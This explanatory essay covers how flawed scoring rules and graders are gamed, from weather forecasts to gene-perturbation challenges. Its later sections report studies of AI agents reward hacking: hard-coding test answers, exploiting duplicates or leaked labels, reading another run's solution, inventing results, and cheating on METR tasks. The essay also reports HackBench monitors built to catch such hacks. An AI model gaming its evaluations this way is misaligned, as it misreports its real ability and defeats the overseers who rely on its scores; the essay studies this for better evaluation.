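The database check has some merit, because leaving a forbidden booking alone is the right outcome and the table suggests that agents often fail to do it. If 19 of the 50 tasks are impossible, then DeepSeek R1, which passed five tasks in all, failed at least 14 of those 19. In those failures, apart from runs that crashed, it must have changed something it shouldn't have.

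But the check passes both an agent that read the policy and refused and one that never read the request. This is another faulty grader. The rule of one point per completed task is sound, but the script counts a lack of response as completion. The total also doesn't show how many of the possible tasks the better agents completed. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, so it could have completed 27 of the 31 possible tasks, or only 8 of them plus all 19 refusals.

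The repairs Zhu and co-authors describe were to another benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of its checks looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the command had run, which inflated results by 32.5%. Another had a shortcut that inflated them by about 10%. The audit also found that 13 of 46 problems in the web-browser part of OSWorld had broken because real websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

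*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still describes the airline check as a rigorous test of whether the agent understood the task and took the right actions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses the airline tasks of a successor, tau2-bench, which has separate tools for reading data and changing it. An evaluator could therefore require an agent to look up the booking before a refusal counts. A program that looks up every booking and then stops would still pass the impossible tasks, so it seems better to also report results for possible and impossible tasks separately.

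### Why squared error favours the average

On some benchmarks, models predict many numbers at once, such as rainfall at every point on a map. Evaluators usually add up the squared errors, so a flat, blurred prediction can beat a detailed one that is slightly out of place.

Suppose that a map has ten squares and that 10 mm of rain falls on the fourth.

| Forecast | Total squared error |
| --- | --- |
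| 10 mm on square 5 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 |
| 1 mm on every square | 81 + 9 = 90 |
| 5 mm on squares 4 and 5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

A forecaster who predicts one heavy shower but places it one square off is penalized twice, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where it stayed dry. Spreading the same total over the whole map incurs less than half that penalty and requires no knowledge of where the shower will be.

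Squared error is proper. If one heavy shower is equally likely to fall on square 4 or square 5, the expected amount on each is 5 mm, and a forecaster asked for the expected amount should give that figure. But the score depends only on the expected amounts, so it gives no credit for knowing that there will be one heavy shower rather than two light ones.

The same arithmetic shows how strongly a model's predictions must correlate with the truth to beat the average. Suppose the true values have variance v, and the predictions have the same average and variance and have correlation r with the truth. The model's expected squared error is 2v(1 − r), while always predicting the average gives v, so the model wins only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.4, its error is 1.2v, although its predictions are informative. Shrinking each prediction's deviation from the average to 40% of its size lowers the error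 to 0.84v, and the model wins. A model can therefore lose to the average because its predictions carry no information or because they vary too widely for the information they carry.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

This distinction matters in biology, where researchers switch genes off or turn them up and measure how the activity of all other genes changes. Several teams have trained large neural networks to predict these changes, hoping to replace some laboratory experiments.

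*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning networks with very simple methods. One test used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes that experimenters had made more active. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline predicts the effect of a pair by adding the changes caused by each gene alone, and never uses the data on pairs. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

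The additive baseline by definition can't find pairs whose joint effect is surprising. None of the networks did better at finding them than a program that predicts no change.

For single genes that the networks had not seen perturbed, the simplest baseline predicted the average response over all the perturbations in the training data. None of the deep networks consistently beat this baseline or a simple linear model. For most genes, the networks scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same response to every perturbation. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real responses.

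In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer also report a simple baseline that beats the best deep models. In *Systema*, a study of ten data sets, average responses performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

Squared error favours averages, but the evidence suggests that this doesn't fully explain the results. In the test on pairs, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes, which doesn't depend on the size of the predictions, and got the same overall result. Squared error can also show when a model has learned something useful. In the single-gene test, the one method that consistently beat the average on this score was a linear model that had learned from perturbations in a different type of cell.

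Weak baselines seem to explain some of the earlier claims. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the networks, compared it on single-gene perturbations with a no-change prediction, a model based on gene networks, and CPA, which was not designed for unseen perturbations. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and co-authors, the linear model in the original tests of scGPT appears to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

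The average response is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. Like climatology, it comes from real measurements. ekernf01 points out in *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* that it contains real biological findings, which could impress a reader who didn't know they came from a baseline.

Ahlmann-Eltze and co-authors asked the builders of all the networks to review their code. CPA's builders thought there was a mistake and sent a correction, but the corrected version did worse, so the paper reports the original result. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which presents a later network, adopted the linear model as one of its baselines. But Ahlmann-Eltze and co-authors used only four data sets, all from cancer cells. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says "the jury is still out" and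 cites newer studies that found measures on which the large networks do better.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a contest on this problem in 2025. More than 300 teams submitted final predictions of how human stem cells respond when experimenters silence a gene. The organisers used three measures:

- Mean absolute error, the average size of the error over all genes.
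- A differential expression score, for naming the genes whose activity rises or falls.
- A perturbation discrimination score, for predictions that lie closer to the true response to their own perturbation than to the responses to others.

The discrimination score was meant to catch a failure that an error measure can miss. A program that always predicts the average gives all perturbations the same response, so it can't tell them apart. But one of the teams showed during the contest that the score depends on the scale of the predictions.

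A made-up case with two genes shows how. Perturbation A changes them by 4 and 4, and perturbation B by 1 and 0. A cautious prediction for A is 1 and 1. The sum of absolute differences is 6 from A and 1 from B, so the prediction fails. Multiplying it by 100 makes the sums 192 from A and 199 from B, so it passes, even though its absolute error has grown from 6 to 192.

The absolute error should have penalised this, but the organisers scored every measure against a baseline of training-set averages and gave no penalty for doing worse than that baseline. Almost every model did worse on absolute error. As gmdbioinformatics explains in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, being wildly wrong then lowered a team's score no more than being slightly wrong. Contestants could therefore gain by reporting effects far larger than they believed, which made the combined score improper.

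The third-place team chose its scaling factor to improve the discrimination score, and the runner-up worked out that this score counted about twice as much as the differential expression score. One participant, lcmchris, wrote in *Virtual cell challenge* that the discrimination score decided almost the whole contest.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concedes that models do not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all measures. It says that the effect of prediction scale on the score "isn't a bug per se", because the score mostly rewards getting the pattern of changes right, and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression. That is a fair defence of the winners, because multiplying noise by 100 only gives larger noise, and no trivial predictor won. The defence works less well for the score, since a biologist who wants to know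 how strongly a gene responds can't use a prediction that is a hundred times too large.

The organisers didn't want to change the rules halfway through, so they added a Generalist Prize of $100,000 for the best average rank over seven measures. Only the 50 entries with the highest original scores were eligible. A team from Altos Labs won. A team called Mean Predictors came third in this ranking, according to Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026).

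The wider set of measures also had problems. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* reports that Arc's code for one of them gave unexpectedly high scores to predictions averaged over many cells, which would be a fault in the grader. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla writes that measures of this kind mostly capture the average shift, so a model gets little or no credit for predicting how differently individual cells respond.

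Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announces a harder task, in which contestants must predict responses in six cell lines without a training set from the organisers. Anyone who wants to submit an average response will have to take it from other cells.

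## How tuning and training find the flaw in a metric

Some contestants in the Virtual Cell Challenge scaled up their predictions on purpose, but a flaw in a metric can raise scores even when nobody knows about it. In the sea-level pressure example, Gneiting and Raftery got a forecast with almost no spread by choosing the widening factor with the best average score under an improper rule. Any search for higher scores can exploit a flaw unintentionally, whether a researcher compares a few settings, an algorithm trains a model, or an AI agent rewrites code overnight. The more possibilities the search covers, the more likely it is to find the flaw.

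### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. In each variant, people optimise a proxy, a measure that stands in for their real goal.

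| Variant | What goes wrong | A case from forecasting or AI evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal by some error, and the top score tends to have a favourable error. | The winner of Aldous's simulated tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant. |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not at the extremes. | Narrower intervals are usually more useful, but the CWC gives a perfect score to intervals of zero width. |
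| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. | One added line in the prompt made the models in Moon's test abstain far more often, but they still ignored the threshold. |
| Adversarial | Someone sets out to game the proxy. | Researchers designed the null model's one irrelevant reply to mislead a language-model judge. |

Only the adversarial variant requires someone who wants to cheat. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to handle, because an evaluator who knows the size of the error can discount high scores accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the proxy can work well until the search is strong enough to leave the usual range.

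### Choosing the best of many candidates

The weakest kind of search is model selection, in which a researcher scores several candidates and keeps the best. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes it with the equation M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G is the goal and ξ is the error between them.

Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. On average, half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate then comes from error. The winner among 10 candidates scores about 1.1 points above its true quality, and the winner among 1,000 scores about 2.3 points above. The winner among 1,000 is still the better choice, because its true quality is about 2.3 points above the typical candidate's, compared with 1.1 for the winner among 10. The paper therefore finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law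 for normal errors.

The result changes if large errors are more common than large differences in quality, because a higher score can then go with lower quality among the top scorers. For example, if one candidate in a thousand is useless but triggers a flaw worth ten points, a researcher who compares 10 candidates has a 1% chance of including one of these. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Ten points is far more than a good candidate is likely to gain from quality and ordinary luck, so a useless candidate of this kind will almost certainly win any comparison that includes it. A metric can therefore work well for years in a small research group and fail as soon as an automated search begins.

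Testing on more data reduces errors that come from luck, but it doesn't fix an improper score. The informed rain forecaster from earlier correctly gives rain a probability of 0.9 on a third of days and 0.6 on the rest. A researcher tries to improve these forecasts by raising the odds of rain to a power k, where k above 1 makes the forecasts more extreme.

| k | Forecasts | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
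| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.427 | 0.199 |
| 1 (honest) | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.380 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.99 and 0.69 | 0.344 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1.00 and 0.84 | 0.322 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 1.00 and 0.96 | 0.305 | 0.281 |

She keeps the honest forecasts if she selects by Brier score, but if she selects by absolute error, she keeps k = 8, the most extreme setting on her list. More test days only make that choice more certain. She may well report the result as a tuned model with 20% less error.

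### Training on the metric

That researcher could choose only from the five settings she had listed. A training algorithm instead repeatedly changes the model a little in whatever direction lowers the average penalty, so it can produce forecasts nobody thought to try.

The expected absolute error of a forecast p is linear in p, with slope 1 − 2q, where q is the probability of the event. If the chance of rain is 0.7, each rainy day pushes the forecast up and each dry day pushes it down by the same amount. Rainy days outnumber dry ones by seven to three, so the average push is 0.4 upwards, whether the forecast is currently 0.5, 0.7 or 0.99.

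The slope of the expected Brier score is 2(p − q), which shrinks to zero as the forecast p approaches the true probability q. Suppose q is 0.7, and training starts from a forecast of 0.5 and moves it by a tenth of the slope at each step. The first step takes the forecast to 0.54 under both scores. Under absolute error, the forecast keeps rising by 0.04 a step, passes 0.7 after the fifth step and reaches 1 on the thirteenth. Under the Brier score, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.7, and the forecast is 0.69 after thirteen steps.

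Neural networks usually compute a number z and convert it to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the event's true probability is q, the slope of the expected absolute error in z is (1 − 2q) · p(1 − p). When q is 0.7, this slope is always negative, so training pushes p toward 1. The slope gets closer to zero as p approaches 1, so training slows, but p never settles at 0.7. When q is below 0.5, the same process drives p toward 0.

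With enough training on absolute error, a flexible model would give nearly the same forecast for a 51% chance of rain as for a 99% chance. Its forecasts would show only which outcome is more likely. Absolute error can still be suitable for training on amounts, such as millimetres of rain, because the best forecast under it is the median, which is often useful. For a yes/no outcome, the median is 0 or 1 unless the chances are equal.

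Many tasks have no formula for quality, so developers often train one network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train a language model to score well with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this can go wrong. In the causal variant, if informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it may then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper describes the adversarial variant as unlikely in its own experiments, because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, but warns that later systems might be.

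### Agents that can read the scoring script

In 2026 several groups tested such systems, mostly using a set-up called autoresearch, which a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised. An AI agent gets a data set, a scoring script and a file it may edit. It changes the file, runs the script, keeps the change if the score improves and starts again, often hundreds of times with no human watching. Unlike a training algorithm, the agent can read the script and work out what would raise the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

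Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran this loop on a problem from their own app, which checks how well people have memorised the Quran. A program had to identify the recited verses from a noisy speech-recognition transcript and split the text between them, or reject the recording if it wasn't a recitation. The score added up the errors in identifying verses, splitting the text and rejecting non-recitations, and a program that rejected everything scored 2.0. The coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had three runs each, and each run was limited to one hour or 30 experiments.

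All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. The Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, when progress slowed. The Codex runs continued for 16 to 30 experiments and hard-coded answers to particular recordings into their programs. One of these programs contained a garbled transcript and the number of the verse it came from.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First study: average score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
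| First study: verse numbers written into each program | 0 | 19 to 41 |
| Second study: average score on unseen recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: the same, leaving out the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Lower scores are better. In the first study, Codex's average score was about a tenth of Claude's. Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which got 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

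The instructions didn't rule this out. The agents had to lower the score, which the script measured on the same recordings they were working with. When a program got a recording wrong, the script also printed the correct verse numbers. Codex followed the stated objective, while Claude Code behaved as if there were an unstated one and even refused to add special cases for single recordings.

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents they had done so, stopped printing the correct answers and isolated the runs from each other. This time, none of the programs contained memorised verse numbers. Because they made all four changes at once, it is unclear which ones mattered.

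Codex's general algorithm was also slightly better than Claude's on unseen recordings. Its total was worse because one run accepted a recording it should have rejected. The test set had only two such recordings, so the mistake lowered the score by 0.5. The memorised answers in the first study had therefore inflated the scores of programs that may have been good anyway.

The isolation was necessary because agents had been using information not meant for them. One Codex run read another run's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, so the researchers discarded it and started again. Claude Code twice saved notes addressed to future runs.

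### Shortcuts that look like ordinary modelling

The flaw in the Quran study was an accident, but Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in *BAITBENCH* to measure how often agents use them. Its three tasks use made-up tabular data. Each has a public test set, which the agent can score itself on, and a hidden one.

- In the first task, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device. A row's target is the sum of a part that depends on its features, an offset specific to the source, and noise. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up a source's past values and average them. The hidden set contains only new sources.
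- In the second task, each public test row has near-duplicates in the training data with exactly the same target, which the agent can copy. The hidden rows have no duplicates.
- In the third task, the features are random noise and the labels are coin flips. No honest method can beat 50% accuracy except by luck.

In the third task, an agent can score well by luck if the public test set is small. At the smallest size, the set has 20 labels. If an agent tries 100 programs that guess at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets 15 or more right. With 20,000 labels, the best of 100 would typically get about 51% right.

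Prasad and colleagues ran each of seven agents on 180 versions of the tasks. In half the runs, the prompt included a validity rule that warned against problems such as leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. Two language models then judged whether each submitted solution was reward hacking. A third model, from a family that wasn't among the agents, gave similar results.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | With the rule |
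| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rate was 57.1% overall, 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the task with duplicates and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Agents in the coin-flip task often used the test labels to choose between models, but the judges counted this only if the final program depended on it. Kimi's low figure is misleading because more than half its runs recorded no experiments.

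It is debatable whether all of this is cheating. A phone company that wants to predict next month's usage for its existing customers should look at each customer's past usage. The same method fails for new customers, but the agents' basic instructions didn't mention new sources and told them only to minimise error. The judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation that ended up on the wrong target. So the 60.2% measures how often agents pursued the metric at the expense of a goal nobody had told them about. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which doesn't require bad intent.

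The 54.0% rate is harder to excuse because those agents had read a rule warning against the shortcuts they used. The rule lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference, with rates of 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its flagged runs and questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its flagged runs.

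### When instructions do help

Other experiments suggest that telling agents not to cheat works fairly well. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave long machine-learning tasks to agents based on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. In preliminary runs, the agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited hacking. The hacks that did occur were of a few kinds, such as making up results or reporting only the best random seeds.

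Prasad and colleagues saw something similar before they built their benchmark. They ran Karpathy's original autoresearch project with five agents and found no cheating, even when they told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results or set targets the agents couldn't reach. On PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve a small language model, none of four runs cheated under the original rules. After the researchers removed the rules against specific cheats, four out of five runs did. The samples were small, and the runs differed in length. In another early test, a single instruction to log experiments seemed to eliminate cheating in three runs, but the much larger benchmark didn't show a similar effect.

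One way to reconcile these findings is that agents mostly obey a ban on obvious cheating, such as training on the test questions or inventing results. Averaging a user's past values is a normal modelling technique, so an agent has to think about what the model is for to see that the averaging breaks the rule. No study has tested this directly by varying the type of shortcut and the wording of the ban together.

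### HackBench and the ZeroPredictor

Because their agents hacked so rarely, Li and colleagues had to create most of the examples for HackBench, a test of whether language models can spot reward hacking in records of agents' work. Of its 169 records, 41 contain natural hacks. For the other 128, a language model inserted a hack into a real run and adjusted the later outputs to match. HackBench therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents hack.

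The researchers also went through the scoring of 12 of the 13 tasks to find what an agent could exploit. Several of the exploits are degenerate predictors:

- **Video prediction.** A model sees ten frames of moving digits and predicts the next ten. The frames are mostly black, so under squared error a prediction near the average of each pixel beats a slightly misaligned real attempt, as with the rainfall map. The researchers saw this happen, in the form of a saved "ZeroPredictor".
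- **Reading text from images.** The score is the number of character errors divided by the length of the true text. A rambling transcription can score well above 1, while a model that outputs nothing scores exactly 1, and lower is better.
- **Robot control.** A simulated one-legged robot should hop forward, but it also earns points for staying upright. A robot that never moves collects about 1,000 points.
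- **Serving a language model.** The score measures speed but not the quality of the replies, so a program can return made-up text almost instantly.

Most entries in this list describe what an agent could do, based on the scoring code. The ZeroPredictor entry records an actual case but gives no score.

Some of the listed exploits could also be legitimate simplifications. In one task, an agent has to teach an image classifier new classes without making it forget the old ones. The exploit is to leave a pretrained network unchanged and assign each new image to the class whose average it most resembles. This performs as well as InfLoRA, an established method, but Li and colleagues object that a method can't be shown to prevent forgetting if the model learns nothing. That is true if the purpose is to study forgetting, but a user who only wants an accurate classifier would have good reason to prefer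 the simpler program. Its success would suggest that the benchmark is too easy, much as the average response did for the gene networks.

Even specialists find it hard to tell which gains are legitimate. Li and colleagues describe how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied agents in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Some agents froze parts of the model or stopped training as soon as it reached the target. METR needed the person who runs the contest to say which of these gains were legitimate.

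The researchers tested monitors by giving each one the full record of a run and asking which commands carried out the hack. The typical record has 264 commands, and one of them is part of a hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 of 64.88 out of 100. It found 73% of the hacking commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack. Most of the other monitors scored between 50 and 62, and GLM-5.2 scored 32.

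This use of F1 gives trivial strategies low scores. A monitor that flagged every command would score no more than about 8. But every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would flag a run that contains none, which matters a great deal if most real runs are free of hacks.

### A line of agents that hacked less

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that agents produced by selection on a score hacked their rewards less, although one would expect them to do so more if such selection encourages hacking. Their company, Weco AI, let one research agent rewrite the code of another. Over eight days the first agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept the seven that improved on the best grade so far.

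The researchers then tested three agents from this line on a task not used in the selection, which was to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips. Each agent could see how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers also ran each program in a real training job. They counted a program as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed in the real job or kept less than half of the gain.

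| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Weco's own agent, built by people | 39% |

The rates come from 38 combinations of program and training job, so the fall from 55% to 32% is from 21 combinations to 12. The final agent's advantage over the one built by people is only three combinations. Honest work can also fail this test, because a small gain in one component often disappears inside a larger program. For these reasons, and because the task is so different, the 32% isn't comparable with the 57.1% from the planted shortcuts.

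The way the system graded agents may have helped reduce the hacking. Each agent improved its solutions using one set of data but was graded on a hidden set, so a rewrite that encouraged overfitting would tend to lower the grade. The final agent also reminded its language model in every coding prompt that hidden data would decide the score. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes reduced the hacking. A penalty for suspiciously high scores, which looks relevant, never changed which solution the agent picked.

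They also report that the agent repaired a broken scoring script instead of exploiting it. The script failed every test case whenever one crashed. But that bug could only lower the agent's grade, so fixing it could also raise its score. A bug in the agent's favour would be a more informative test.

Luck is a problem at this level too. If a rewrite wins because of a noisy grade, every later version builds on it. That can easily happen in a search through 99 candidates, so tests on tasks not used for selection are stronger evidence than the rising grades.

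### Three readings for one model

Reward hacking can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

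| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Each rule also has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have managed honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports that the estimate from the remaining data had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

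The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so the two higher figures would have been doubtful even without the cheating.

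## Testing a metric before using it

Evaluators can check a metric for flaws before a tuning run or a coding agent exposes them. The easiest tests need only the formula or the scoring script, so evaluators can run them before anyone submits a forecast. Other tests need the benchmark's questions, and calculating error bars for a comparison requires the results.

### Inventing a known truth

In a real contest nobody knows the true probabilities, but an evaluator can make some up:

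1. Choose true probabilities for the outcomes, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
2. Compute the expected score of a forecast that reports exactly those probabilities.
3. Search for another report with a better expected score.

Suppose the metric is the average probability that forecasters gave to what happened, with higher scores better. For yes/no events, this is the average of 1 − |p − y|, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists as an example of an improper rule.

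The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. To sharpen it, the evaluator squares each probability and divides by the total, so that the three add up to 1 again. That gives 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, with an expected score of

0.5 × 0.658 + 0.3 × 0.237 + 0.2 × 0.105 = 0.42.

| Report | Mean probability given to the outcome | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.38 | −1.03 |
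| 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 (squared) | 0.42 | −1.09 |
| 0.415, 0.322, 0.263 (square roots) | 0.36 | −1.05 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | minus infinity |

A single false report that beats the honest one proves the rule is improper. With three outcomes, an evaluator can try every report in whole percentage points, since there are only 5,151. A contest with 130 bins needs an optimisation routine instead. For the multibin log score, Bracher solved some cases exactly and the rest numerically.

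A search that finds no counterexample proves much less. If the three outcomes are equally likely, every report gives an average probability of one third to the outcome, so the improper metric passes. The evaluator should therefore try many true distributions, including lopsided ones. Even then, only algebra can show that a rule is proper for every distribution. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that whether a rule is proper doesn't depend on any data.

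The Brier score and the log score have already been proved proper, so a search for trivial predictors that beat serious models is most useful when organisers have changed a standard rule. The search should run on the actual scoring script, because floors, credit for near misses and the treatment of blank entries may appear only in the code.

Some metrics, such as calibration error, can only be computed on a whole set of forecasts. To test one, the evaluator has to choose a true probability for every case and simulate complete data sets as large as the benchmark will be. The size matters because, when data are limited, a constant forecast can score better on calibration error than the true probabilities.

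### Outcomes drawn from a model's own forecasts

Invented truths may look nothing like the forecasts that people submit, so an evaluator can make the test more realistic by treating an existing model's forecasts as the truth. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) describes how an evaluator can simulate outcomes from a probabilistic forecast and then score the forecast on those outcomes. If the model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains in 70% of the simulations, so its forecasts are correct there by construction, however badly it predicts real outcomes.

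The evaluator then alters the forecasts and scores both versions on the same simulated outcomes. The evaluator can square the forecasts to sharpen them, take square roots to flatten them, mix them with the base rate, or replace a random tenth of them with blanks. Any gain in expected score proves that the rule is improper, because the altered forecasts are known to be false.

The test should compare expected scores, because a false forecast often scores better than an honest one by luck. In the three-outcome example, the squared forecast gets a better log score than the honest one whenever the most likely outcome happens, which is half the time. Over 1,000 simulated outcomes, its log score is worse by 0.062 on average, with a standard error of 0.012, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

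Trying the same alterations on real outcomes instead of simulated ones can mislead, because an alteration may correct an error in the real forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but an underconfident model reports 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. Squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 recovers the true ones, and its expected log score improves from −1.05 to −1.03. An overconfident model that reports 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105 improves from −1.09 to −1.03 if we take square roots and rescale. The log score is strictly proper, so both gains come from better forecasts, not from a flaw in the metric.

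Bracher's proof that the score is improper rests on expected scores. His optimised influenza forecasts also scored better than the originals on real outcomes, though some of that gain could have come from the originals being too spread out.

Meteorologists sometimes use past outcomes to judge whether a metric can be hedged. For forecasts that name a category, *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes hedging as relabelling forecasts after the fact, using the observed record, to improve the average score. By that standard, accuracy can be hedged on Finley's data, because changing all his "tornado" forecasts to "no tornado" raises it. But accuracy is proper, and the relabelling relies on knowing that most of his warnings would be false alarms, which Finley didn't know when he issued them.

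Simulation also finds only the flaws that the chosen alterations can expose. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) compares calibration metrics on 26 data sets, some of them deliberately miscalibrated. It names the CWC as one of the two most dependable metrics, although the CWC gives a perfect score to intervals of zero width.

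The CWC can pass such a test. Take correct 90% intervals for a normal distribution, with η = 10. Halving their width lowers coverage to 59% and makes the CWC about twelve times worse, while widening them by 50% makes it 1.5 times worse. A tester who tries only moderate changes in either direction will conclude that the metric works. Wibbeke and colleagues were also asking a different question, whether metrics give consistent results on how well calibrated a data set is. A metric can give results consistent with the others on ordinary forecasts and still be easy to game.

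### Entering degenerate predictors

Once the benchmark exists, the evaluator can enter predictors that use no information about the individual cases. These are quick to write, and different ones expose different flaws in the metric.

| Entry | What a high score may reveal |
| --- | --- |
| The base rate every time | The metric ignores discrimination, as calibration error does. |
| 0 or 1 every time | The metric rewards false certainty, as absolute error does. |
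| Empty sets, full sets, or a random mixture of both | Spare coverage in some cases makes up for misses in others, as in the CWC. |
| Random answers or alarms | The metric turns luck into credit, as point adjustment does. |
| The mean of the training data | The metric favours blurred predictions, or the models have learned little. |
| The last observed value | The series changes slowly, so the task is easy. |
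| No action, an empty reply, or "I don't know" | The grader counts silence as success, as it did for the idle agent on τ-bench. |

The trivial predictors used to test a metric need some tuning, because contestants will tune their own entries. Under PA%K, sparse random alarms scored almost nothing, but frequent ones scored much better. The predictors should also suit the task. For pairs of genes, *Systema* averaged the responses to each gene alone, and used the overall average for a gene missing from the training data.

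A high score for a degenerate predictor doesn't prove the metric is bad. The task may be easy, or the data may be too noisy for any method to do better. To tell which is true, the evaluator needs a predictor that should do well. In the workshop paper *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) made one for the gene experiments. They split the cells that had received the same perturbation into two random halves and used one half to predict the other. They call this a technical duplicate and treat its score as a ceiling.

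If the duplicate scores far better than the mean and the models don't, the data hold a signal that the models have missed. If the duplicate does no better than the mean, the noise may be too great. Under squared error, let v be the variance of the true effects and s the noise variance in the average of each half. The expected errors are then

- v + s for the mean,
- 2s for the duplicate,
- s for a model that knows the true effects.

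The duplicate therefore beats the mean only if v is greater than s. With v = 1 and s = 2, the mean has an error of 3, the duplicate has an error of 4, and perfect knowledge would give an error of 2. So the duplicate is a useful reference but not an upper limit on performance, since a good model could beat it by a wide margin on noisy data.

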